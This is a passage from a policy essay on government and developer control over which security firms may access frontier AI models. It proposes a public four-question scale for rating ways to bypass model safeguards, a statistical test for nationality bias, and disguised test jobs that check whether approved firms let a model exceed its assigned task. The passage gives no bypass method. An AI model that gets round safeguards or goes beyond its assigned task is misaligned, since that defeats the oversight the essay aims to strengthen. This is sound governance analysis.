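Even so, personal relations seem to have affected the decision. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an official who said that everybody had called Anthropic "a bad actor", and that people who had wanted to give it a chance were now having doubts. How a company responds to a warning is relevant to safety, because a developer that ignores reports of flaws is dangerous. But a company's politeness doesn't show how good its safeguards are. If an authority gives no technical reasons, it is hard to tell whether it was judging the company's safeguards or its manners.

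The threat of withdrawal can also influence companies even if no one carries it out. One person told Axios that the directive had created a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. A security firm that depended on being on a government list might hesitate to publish research that embarrassed a ministry. Leicht describes a subtler method, in which officials never refuse a model but take longer and longer to test it.

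Developers could abuse the same power. Anthropic or OpenAI could turn down a security firm that had published damaging research about its models, and cite a breach of policy. The firm might be able to use the other company's models instead, whereas it would have no such alternative if the US government chose the intermediaries. This is an advantage of leaving the choice to developers, but only while several of them have comparable models.

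Independent bodies and accreditation schemes would be harder to use for favouritism if they had to apply published criteria and explain their decisions, though politicians could still appoint loyal board members or threaten the budget. Accreditation leaves the least room for favouritism because assessors check specific requirements. However, standards bodies often take years to agree on those requirements, and several generations of models might be released in that time.

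The test for an emergency stop should also be public. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score each way of bypassing a model's safeguards on four questions:

1. How much does it add to what attackers can already do with existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

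Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would have scored very low on the first question. The companies writing the scale would also be judged by it, so an outside body should decide which scores justify a stop.

### A record that would show who does better

Each authority could publish how many firms it approved, refused and suspended, along with its reasons and how long the decisions took. It could leave out the names of refused firms. Appeal results would help too, but if an outside panel overturned very few refusals, that might be because the original decisions were good or because the panel was timid.

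A better check would be for an independent panel to re-decide a random sample of past applications without knowing the original decisions. The sample should include approvals as well as refusals, because firms approved by mistake do not appeal.

The panel could also test for bias with pairs of invented applications that were identical except that one firm was American and the other was from an allied country with no published restrictions. Suppose an authority received 100 such pairs and approved only one of the two applications in 24 of them. If nationality made no difference, the American firm should win about half of those 24. If it won 20, that would be strong evidence that nationality mattered, since a split that uneven happens by chance only about once in 650 tries. The panel could use the same method to test for bias based on a firm's size or its criticism of the government.

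An authority needs to choose careful firms as well as make fair decisions. To check this, an auditor would send the same disguised test jobs to firms that each authority had approved, and compare how many accepted a fraudulent client or let the model go beyond its assigned task. For a fair comparison, a developer could take firms that qualified under both its own rules and an accreditation scheme, and randomly assign each one to be supervised by either authority for a year. If the firms supervised under the scheme did as well on the test jobs as those supervised by the developer, and the scheme was fairer to foreign and small applicants, the case for accreditation would be stronger than the case for leaving appointments to the developer.

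Emergency stops need their own record, because an authority that never intervened would look good on most other measures. After each stop, the authority should give its evidence to outside specialists, who would publish a verdict within a month, leaving out any dangerous details. The government would have a strong case for keeping its veto if the specialists usually found a serious risk that the developer had missed. If they usually found what Stamos said he found in June, the veto should go to someone else.
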